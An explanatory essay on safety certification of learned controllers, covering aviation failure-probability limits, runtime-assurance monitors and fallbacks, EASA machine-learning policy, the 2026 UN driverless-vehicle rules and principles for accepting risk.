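The probability limits are order-of-magnitude figures. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a probability up to three times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

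Each limit applies to a failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft together with all the failures and errors that can cause it. For example, leaving the runway at high speed is a failure condition, and a broken camera is one possible cause. A camera that breaks once in 10,000 hours may be acceptable if a backup keeps the aircraft on the runway. But with very narrow exceptions, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

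Two further rules stop makers from using averages to hide a weakness. First, the FAA normally expects them to assume that the aircraft is in any weather it is designed for. If a taxiing network fails in rain and the aircraft is approved for rain, the maker cannot reduce the failure rate by arguing that it rains only 5% of the time. Second, if a failure matters only during one phase of flight, such as landing, the maker must meet the limit for that phase and cannot average the risk over the whole flight.

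### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators developed the figure around the certification of Concorde, as the FAA's guidance recounts:

1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's own systems, or one per ten million hours.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together could have a probability of 10^-7 per hour.
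4. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that there were a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9.

EASA calls the assumption of a hundred conditions arbitrary. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

The limit is strict for one failure condition but less so for an aircraft type as a whole. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. If there were a hundred such conditions, the fleet would have six catastrophes on average. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

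### Why testing cannot reach it

The zero-failure bound requires three billion failure-free flight hours to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 explain why software has no easy way around this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers three methods, including direct testing and reliability-growth models. Direct testing takes too long. Reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, also need far too much data to support a figure this small.

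In the third method, separate teams write several versions of a program so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same cases difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system to the same limit.

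Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through belief. Suppose an assessor begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After software runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. Showing that the chance of failure in the next hour is one in a billion takes about a billion failure-free hours. An assessor could start with a more favourable opinion of the software, based on good engineering, mathematical proof or experience with similar programs. But to reach a figure near 10^-9 after a test of feasible length, the assessor must have been almost that confident beforehand, and nobody knows how to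 justify such confidence numerically. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise against designs that depend on software reliability too high to demonstrate.

### What aviation does for ordinary software

Airliners have relied on flight-control software for decades, and regulators approve it without a failure rate. The FAA distinguishes failures, such as a broken wire or a worn pump, from errors, which are mistakes in the requirements, design or code. Engineers can describe failures with a rate. The probability figures apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable".

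Makers address errors through development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes that is more rigorous where the consequences are worse. The usual standard for software is DO-178C. The team writes down what the program must do, traces each requirement to code and tests, and has other people check the work. At the highest level, for software that could cause a catastrophe, the tests must also show that every condition in every decision can affect the outcome. Regulators accept this evidence of care in place of a measured failure rate, which nobody could obtain.

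Learned controllers fit badly into this scheme. Their mistakes are built in, as software errors are, so the same image produces the same wrong answer every time. But engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "recognise the runway" to particular numbers in a network, and a single image may exercise every line of its code, so testing every line shows little. They can estimate how often the network fails, as they would for a pump, but the estimate holds only for images like those in the test.

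### A failure budget

Suppose tests support a rate of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours for a learned controller, and each of these would destroy the aircraft if nothing intervened. The controller is then 100,000 times too unreliable for a catastrophic failure condition. A monitor and a fallback must deal with the rest:

| If an unhandled failure would be | Share of controller failures that may get through | Staged failures to handle without a mishap, for 95% confidence |
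|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

To divide this allowance, engineers need to know how the protection can fail. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes a 2026 paper by S. Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor. It has a measured miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of delays, from which Kaczmarek derives a bound on the risk over a set period. A simple version for the aircraft is

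P(catastrophe per hour) ≤ λ (m + d + f) + φ f

Here λ is the controller's failure rate, 10^-4 per hour. The monitor misses a failure with probability m, its alarm comes too late with probability d, and the fallback fails after taking over with probability f. φ is the number of false alarms per hour. They matter because each one hands control to the fallback, which can itself fail. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a possible budget is:

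| Event | Opportunities per hour | Permitted probability each time | Contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses a failure | 10^-4 | 3 in a million | 3 × 10^-10 |
| Alarm comes too late | 10^-4 | 2 in a million | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Fallback fails after any alarm | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 1 in 2.2 million | 5 × 10^-10 |

The contributions add up to 10^-9. Ten of every eleven takeovers follow a false alarm, so without false alarms the fallback could fail 11 times as often per takeover and still meet the standard.

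The limit on late alarms is also stricter than it looks. Suppose the monitor takes half a second on average and its delays follow an exponential distribution, in which long delays are rare but possible. For only 2 alarms in a million to come too late, the aircraft must survive for 6.6 seconds after the controller fails, 13 times the average delay. An aircraft about to touch down may not have that long. Engineers can reduce false alarms by letting the aircraft get closer to danger before the monitor reacts, but Al-Eryani notes that this uses up the same margin for recovery.

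Current monitors fall far short of these figures. The rain detector that Sinha and colleagues built for the taxiing aircraft can keep its miss rate below 5%. If the rest of the system were perfect, that would allow one catastrophe per 200,000 hours, which is acceptable for a major failure condition but 5,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Lowering the bound to 3 in a million would take more than 333,000 calibration runs with a fault, and a total variation distance of 0.001 between the calibration and operating distributions would be more than 300 times the allowance for misses.

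Proof can replace some of this testing. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) covers systems whose state can be observed only indirectly, through signals. It defines a correct monitor as one that raises an alarm for every unsafe sequence of signals up to a fixed length, and for no safe one. If a computer verifies that a monitor is correct in this sense, m is zero within the model, leaving the chance that the model is wrong. Other guarantees are less useful for the budget. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which studies a relative of the barrier certificates that the betting monitor tests, guarantees a limit on false alarms but measures the monitor's accuracy only by experiment.

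### A broken monitor and a pilot as the fallback

A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, since a monitor that raises no alarm looks the same whether it is working or broken. Regulators call this a latent failure. EASA sets two extra limits for a catastrophe that takes two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 10^-5 per hour.

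If regulators count the controller's lapses as failures, a controller that fails at 10^-4 per hour exceeds the second limit tenfold, however reliable the monitor is. The maker would have to improve the controller or test the monitor on every flight, so that a fault could not stay hidden for longer than one flight. Such a test can show that the monitor's hardware works, but not that the monitor will recognise an unfamiliar scene.

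If the fallback is a pilot, nobody has to supply a value for f, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, the maker must show that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The maker may then assume in its analysis that the action succeeds. This assumption is generous compared with a limit of one failure in 2.2 million takeovers, given how widely response times vary among drivers who take over from automated cars. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace sound system design, and that a warning must come while the crew can still prevent the catastrophe.

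### When one fault defeats both

As with a human supervisor, multiplying the rates is right only if m is the miss rate in the situations where the controller fails. Suppose the controller and the monitor share a camera, and 1% of the controller's failures come from dirt on the lens that also blinds the monitor. Those failures alone cause a catastrophe once per million hours, a thousand times the limit, even if the monitor catches every other failure. To meet the limit, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the controller's failures could have a cause that also blinds the monitor.

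In addition to probability calculations, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. Its list of causes that can produce several failures at once includes shared sensors, lost power, fire, fluid leaks and mistakes in design or maintenance. Makers look for these causes by examining equipment installed close together, studying outside events such as bird strikes and lightning, and checking for shared errors in design, manufacture and maintenance.

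Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, run a neural network and a simpler backup in isolated parts of the same computer. This separation keeps the backup running if the network's part crashes, but a power failure could still stop both.

Better software can't make up for sensors that give a monitor too little information. Al-Eryani proves this for mobile phone networks, where an attacker may control some of the measurements. If up to q measurements may be false, a monitor can detect danger with certainty only if it could still work out the relevant quantity after losing any 2q of them. When each sensor measures the quantity directly, guarding against one false reading takes three sensors, because if there are only two and they disagree, there is no way to tell which is right. With too few sensors, a safe course and an unsafe one can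 produce identical readings, so any monitor must either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger. Random faults are easier to handle than an attacker, but a monitor with one blinded camera has the same problem.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 turns the idea behind Simplex into an aviation standard. The standards organisation ASTM International first published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a "complex function", such as a neural network, that engineers can't verify by the usual methods. As in Simplex, a monitor can switch control to a fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function. Engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function with rigour that matches the hazard, but can accept weaker evidence for the complex function.

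*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) presents a design, based on the standard, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. The monitor receives the network's output and the aircraft's own signals, and can also use trusted outside data, such as readings from redundant sensors or input from the pilot. The fallback could estimate the aircraft's position from its earlier movement, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. One test case is an insect or dirt on the camera lens, the kind of fault that makes independent data necessary.

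The monitor's limits are based on statistical analysis of simulated runs. About half the runs stayed within a limit of 40 feet from the centre line, and those that started to the left of the line did much better than those that started to the right.

One of their rules raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for about ten seconds. This ignores brief errors that the controller can correct. But an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off course drifts almost 9 metres sideways in ten seconds. That could take it off a taxiway, so the alarm would count as late in the failure budget.

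### European and American policy on machine learning

EASA addresses the gap in development assurance with learning assurance. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA wants checks to focus on the training process and on whether the data are correct, complete and representative. It says the main challenge is to guarantee that a system trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has not seen. The sampled bounds in earlier sections address the same problem, but EASA treats it as one part of a wider process, much as DO-178C treats testing.

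Makers must also define an operational design domain for the learned component. Under EASA's guidance, the system should monitor whether its inputs are inside that domain, so that a network approved for dry runways does not keep steering in snow without anyone noticing.

EASA (2026) divides applications into three levels according to the person's role:

- Level 1 systems assist a person, who keeps the decision.
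- Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with a person and can take on part of the work.
- Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent during the operation.

The levels describe who is in charge, so they don't determine a failure's severity class, which depends on its effects. A Level 1 system that gives pilots misleading advice during landing could still contribute to a catastrophe.

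These rules are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for a three-month consultation. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal sets out a general framework. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In the summer of 2026, EASA also consulted on the third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still has to consolidate the text. Meanwhile, EASA says it already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

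The detailed industry standard is also unsettled. Since 2019, the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, meant to set out a development process for aviation products that use machine learning. It is unclear whether a final version was available by late 2026. The drafts focus on components that finish learning before they enter service.

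In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which change in operation. The FAA proposes to start with lower-risk uses and build on experience. A system that keeps learning would be much harder to approve, because the evidence would describe an earlier version of the controller.

### Can run-time bounding justify a critical role?

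Supporters of run-time bounding argue that it moves the burden of proof from the learned policy to the fallback and the switching rule. Al-Eryani describes both as small and predictable. Aviation already accepts this principle. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a second failure at 10^-6 per hour together meet the catastrophic limit.

The argument works best if engineers give the learned controller no credit, assuming that it may issue any command at any moment and showing that the monitor and fallback keep the aircraft safe regardless. The calculation then no longer depends on the controller's failure rate or on whether its test images were representative. But the monitor and fallback must meet the whole requirement for catastrophic failures by themselves, and they must be conventional equipment with their own sensors.

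That is feasible where trusted measurements can define the danger, as accurate satellite positions can for a taxiing aircraft. Critics reply that learned functions are most useful where no such measurement exists. If a network looks for other aircraft on a runway, a conventional program can't tell when it has missed one, and a program that could would make the network unnecessary. Supporters can answer that checking a result is often easier than producing it. Radar might confirm that a runway is clear without being able to guide the landing, though somebody would then have to show that the radar detects everything that matters.

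The fallback is the other weak point. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but an airliner in cloud and low on fuel has to land. If only the learned function can land it in those conditions, there is no fallback to switch to.

For a learned function whose failure would be major, the evidence needed is feasible to gather, because the monitor may miss up to a tenth of the controller's failures. If the failure would be hazardous, testing the monitor would take thousands of realistic staged failures, which is possible in simulation if the simulator is good enough. If it would be catastrophic, multiplying the controller's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate to meet the target requires rates that nobody has demonstrated and independence that is very hard to show. In that case, the only defensible safety argument seems to be one that gives the controller no credit for reliability.

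The first AI systems approved in Europe may have a much more limited role. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the earliest applications might be runway-overrun warnings for pilots, followed by detection of other aircraft.

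## The 2026 United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Aviation regulators publish the failure rates they will accept, but these rules contain no such number, so a company with a statistical bound on its system's failures still has to argue that the bound is low enough.

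### One set of requirements under two treaties

The forum adopted the requirements in two forms because its members regulate cars differently. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the main differences:

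| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Used by | EU, Japan, South Korea and others | United States, Canada, China and others |
| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it, which accept each other's approvals | A template for national rules |
| Who reviews the safety evidence | The approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |

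Both cover systems that do all of the driving within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. Neither covers driver assistance such as lane keeping.

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet.

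The Global Technical Regulation needed only the forum's vote, but it has no force in a country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start that process, and to explain in writing if it decides it can't adopt the text. China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the draft. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, so neither instrument currently binds Waymo's American service.

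### How good is a competent and careful driver?

The draft that Sidley quotes states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't define the human driver against whom assessors should judge the system.

Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let the manufacturer choose its approach but require it to explain the choice. The manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, as Waymo does in its collision-avoidance tests, or specify how a careful driver behaves and show that the system behaves the same way. The guidance would not favour either approach.

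This leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Average traffic includes drunk drivers, while Waymo's model driver never looks away from the danger. A system could outperform average traffic but not Waymo's model, and two manufacturers could both claim success by comparing their systems with very different drivers. The full guidance document may come too late to help, because the forum could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

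The term "unreasonable risk" is just as imprecise. The engineering association SAE proposed that a performance problem in service should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it happens and how much harm it does. Frequency and harm are the right quantities to analyze, but SAE did not specify values for either.

### The evidence a manufacturer must produce

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, which is its procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last vehicle leaves the road. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. Under draft guidance, they should examine the safety policy, the division of responsibilities, and the qualifications and training of people whose decisions affect safety. Uber had no safety department in 2018 and would have struggled with such an audit. The audit covers only procedures,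 so it can't show that a car recognises a closed lane.

A safety case might include the claim that the car never enters a closed lane. The argument might list the kinds of closure that exist on the roads in question, and the evidence would be results for each kind. The authority reviews the case and can demand demonstrations or more tests. Under proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the authority could also run its own tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or beyond it.

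The results must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. The second requirement addresses one of the assumptions behind every sampled bound, that the simulator resembles the world.

The rules are less demanding about sample sizes. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on how many tests of the fallback are "sufficient". Its revised text dropped a reference to statistical methods and encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose. A separate proposal does encourage calculating how many people should take part in tests. A manufacturer may therefore put a zero-failure bound in its safety case, but it could also argue for fewer tests on other grounds. A British paper from September lists requirements in the rules that have no matching assessment, and vice versa.

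After approval, the vehicles must record safety data. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and any operation outside the operational design domain. According to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, the regular reports also give mileage and operating time. A regulator can use those figures to calculate a manufacturer's failure rate, which IIHS found could not be done for most companies under the American reporting system.

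Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly that safety is getting worse, so the European Commission has also tested earlier warning signs. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Leaving the operational design domain

A manufacturer must describe the system's operational design domain by geography, road type, speed, weather, lighting and traffic, and the system may drive only inside that domain. Some systems rely on a person, the fallback user, to take over at the boundary. If that person doesn't respond, or the system has no fallback user, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means stopping. SAE's proposed guidance would have systems with and without a fallback user aim for a safe place that complies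 with the traffic rules.

Britain has raised several questions about what happens next, such as whether the automated driving must then switch off. The rule also works only if the vehicle detects that it has left its domain. It would not have applied when Waymo's vehicles entered freeway closures, because they were still inside the domain Waymo had declared. The duty to obey traffic rules is more relevant to those cases, as is a requirement for a strategy to detect and follow instructions from police and other road-safety agents. The draft guidance gives "not overtake" as an example of such an instruction, and would let manufacturers rely on remote staff to carry it out.

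### Users, remote staff and learning systems

If a person may have to take over, the vehicle must warn them in time and check that they are ready. Under the adopted text, one sign of readiness is that the person is looking at the part of the scene relevant to driving. However, a person can have their eyes on the road and still be unready to drive, as when Uber's operator looked up about a second before the crash.

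In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter conditions for handing control to a person (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The person would also have to be within reach of the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The car would switch off any entertainment it had allowed, hand over control gradually, and stop safely if the person was still not engaged when the handover time ran out. In vehicles with no driver's seat, passengers must at least be able to request a stop.

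The rules cover remote staff in much less detail. Vehicles must support remote termination, which disables automated driving until someone restores authorisation. The working group left remote assistance, such as Waymo's, for a later version. A British paper suggests that that version might specify what a vehicle must do when expected help doesn't arrive. Until then, the number of cars per worker and the response time are left to each safety case.

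The framework also assumes that a vehicle doesn't learn on the road in ways that change its driving. Every bound based on sampled runs requires the controller to be the one that was tested, and this assumption ensures that only until the next software update. Manufacturers can still retrain a network at headquarters and send it to the fleet. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid a new approval for each updated model. That would save a great deal of work, but after each update the audit would have to replace failure-free runs that the new model hasn't made.

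Japan has asked for a separate discussion of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or find its cause, which makes it hard to explain in a safety case why a fault won't recur.

### Four principles for accepting a risk

None of this settles how small a risk must be. Engineers and regulators in other industries have developed several principles for that decision.

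British law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, usually shortened to ALARP. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As a formula, a company may refuse a precaution only if

C > D × ΔR × V

where C is its cost, ΔR the number of injuries it would prevent, V the value of preventing one, and D the disproportion factor, which is greater than 1.

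Britain's Health and Safety Executive added non-binding guidelines in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

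French railways use a comparison instead. A new system must be, overall, at least as good as an existing one that provides a similar service:

R_new ≤ R_existing

Minimum endogenous mortality, a German principle also used on railways, is based on the death rate of children aged 5 to 15. This rate is the lowest of any age group and is taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death. Railway engineers count ten serious injuries as one death, so the equivalent limit for serious injuries is 1 in 10,000 a year.

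A positive risk balance means that total harm is lower with the new system than without it. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing. Harm to one group may rise if harm to others falls by more.

### One bound under each principle

Suppose a company can show with 95% confidence that its cars cause at most 10^-7 serious injuries per driving hour. By the 3/ε rule, this takes 30 million hours without a serious injury, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. Waymo's record of 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles would support a bound about seven times higher, at the same speed. (Aviation also uses 10^-7 per hour, for hazardous failures, but applies it to each failure condition separately.)

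The bound is a rate per vehicle, so the company has to add facts about people. Suppose it runs 1,000 cars for 5,000 hours a year each, and a frequent passenger spends 500 hours a year on board. The bound then allows at most 0.5 serious injuries a year across the fleet. As a worst case, suppose also that all the injuries happen to passengers, one passenger is on board at a time, and a tenth of the injuries are fatal.

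| Principle | Limit or comparison | The company's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limits, for a passenger | Death: 1 in 10,000 a year at most; 1 in a million is broadly acceptable | 1 in 200,000 a year | Tolerable if ALARP |
| At least as good as human drivers | About 5.3 × 10^-6 per hour | 10^-7 per hour | Passes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, for a passenger | 10^-4 serious injuries a year | 5 × 10^-5 a year | Passes |
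| Positive risk balance | About 27 a year with human drivers | 0.5 a year | Passes |

The human figures come from Waymo's benchmark for city streets, converted at 25 mph. They count vehicles in serious crashes, not injured people, so the comparison is rough.

The first result depends on the cost of improvement. An extra sensor that halved the injuries would prevent up to 0.25 a year. If preventing one injury is worth £300,000 and D is 3, the company must buy the sensor unless it costs more than £225,000 a year, or £225 per car. This limit depends on the confidence level chosen for the bound. At 50% confidence, the same 30 million clean hours support a bound of 2.3 × 10^-8, and the company could refuse to pay more than about £52 per car. Using the 95% bound is cautious because it requires the company to spend more on safety.

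Under minimum endogenous mortality, the result can depend on how long a person spends in the vehicle. A passenger reaches the limit after 1,000 hours a year, so an attendant who worked on board for 2,000 hours would face up to twice the permitted risk. The British limits would allow this, because the attendant's 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year is well inside the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers.

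The company passes the comparison with human drivers by a wide margin, and would still pass easily if the benchmark were twice the true human rate. The choice of comparison group matters more. If the service replaced a bus line with 5 × 10^-8 serious injuries per passenger hour, the company could no longer show that it was at least as safe. Rates per hour also make slow vehicles look safer than they are, because a car that takes twice as long over a trip exposes its passengers to risk for twice as many hours.

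To work out the risk balance, the company must know what people would have done without the service. Cheap rides may replace train journeys or create new trips, and cars drive empty between passengers. In this example, the balance stays positive as long as more than about 2% of the fleet's driving hours replace human driving. If the bound were only slightly below the human rate, a modest amount of new traffic could make the balance negative.

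The UN test combines parts of these principles. Its requirement of freedom from unreasonable risk is close to the British approach, and its standard of a competent and careful driver is a stricter version of "at least as good". The company in this example would have a strong statistical case if its cars drove only on roads like those they were tested on. It would still have to show that they behave as a careful driver would.

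### Should there be a numerical threshold?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and developers in the United States, supports the Global Technical Regulation but objects that nobody can currently measure the "competent and careful driver" standard. It wants objective performance measures and acceptance criteria for specific scenarios. One practical reason is that US federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own cars. The Alliance also complains that without a benchmark for "sufficient" validation, the duty to test has no defined end.

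A threshold treats every company alike, and a company can't redefine it after seeing its results. But it is hard to show that a new car meets the threshold. No company can drive 30 million hours without a serious injury before launch, and the count starts again with each new version of the software. Thresholds for separate scenarios are easier to test, but a company may then train its system to pass the listed scenarios and neglect the rest.

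Supporters of the safety case can reply that it uses evidence that a single rate leaves out, such as hazard analysis and staged failures. It also forces a company to explain why the evidence applies to the roads where it will operate. But the company writes the case and wants it accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. So an assessor needs the expertise and the authority to reject a well-presented argument.

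Numbers in a safety case would make that easier. The company could state a bound, the conditions it covers and the result that would disprove it. The bound could then be tested against reports from service.

### When a better average is not enough

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower overall rate of harm is not a sufficient test. Two of their objections apply to the example.

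Driverless vehicles may shift risk from some people to others. Suppose human drivers in place of the fleet would have caused 27 serious crashes a year and injured a road worker once every ten years. The driverless cars cause 0.5 serious injuries a year, 0.4 of them to road workers. The fleet still meets the bound and has a positive risk balance, because total harm has fallen by 98%, but the danger to road workers has quadrupled.

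If the city has 2,000 road workers, each now faces a risk of 2 × 10^-4 a year, up from 5 × 10^-5. This exceeds the limit of 10^-4 under minimum endogenous mortality, so a limit on individual risk can be used to detect the shift, but only if someone calculates the risk for road workers separately. A company that reports only totals would miss the problem.

Koopman and Widen's other objection is that a good safety record doesn't excuse negligence. A person who runs a red light and injures someone can't escape liability by pointing to years of careful driving. They argue that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care, with the manufacturer answerable for breaches. On this view, a car that drives past cones into a closed lane breaches that duty even if it hits nobody and the fleet's record is excellent. California's freeway restriction on Waymo followed similar reasoning.

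The main argument on the other side is that delay leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. If regulators kept a fleet off the road for every careless act, people would go back to human drivers, who injure far more people in total.

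That argument is a good reason not to wait for perfection, but it does little to justify leaving a known fault uncorrected. A regulator can let a fleet keep operating where its record is good and restrict it where it repeatedly does something no careful driver would do. The UN rules allow this because they combine a comparison with human drivers, a ban on causing collisions and a duty to obey traffic rules. How strictly authorities apply each requirement will depend on guidance that is still in draft.
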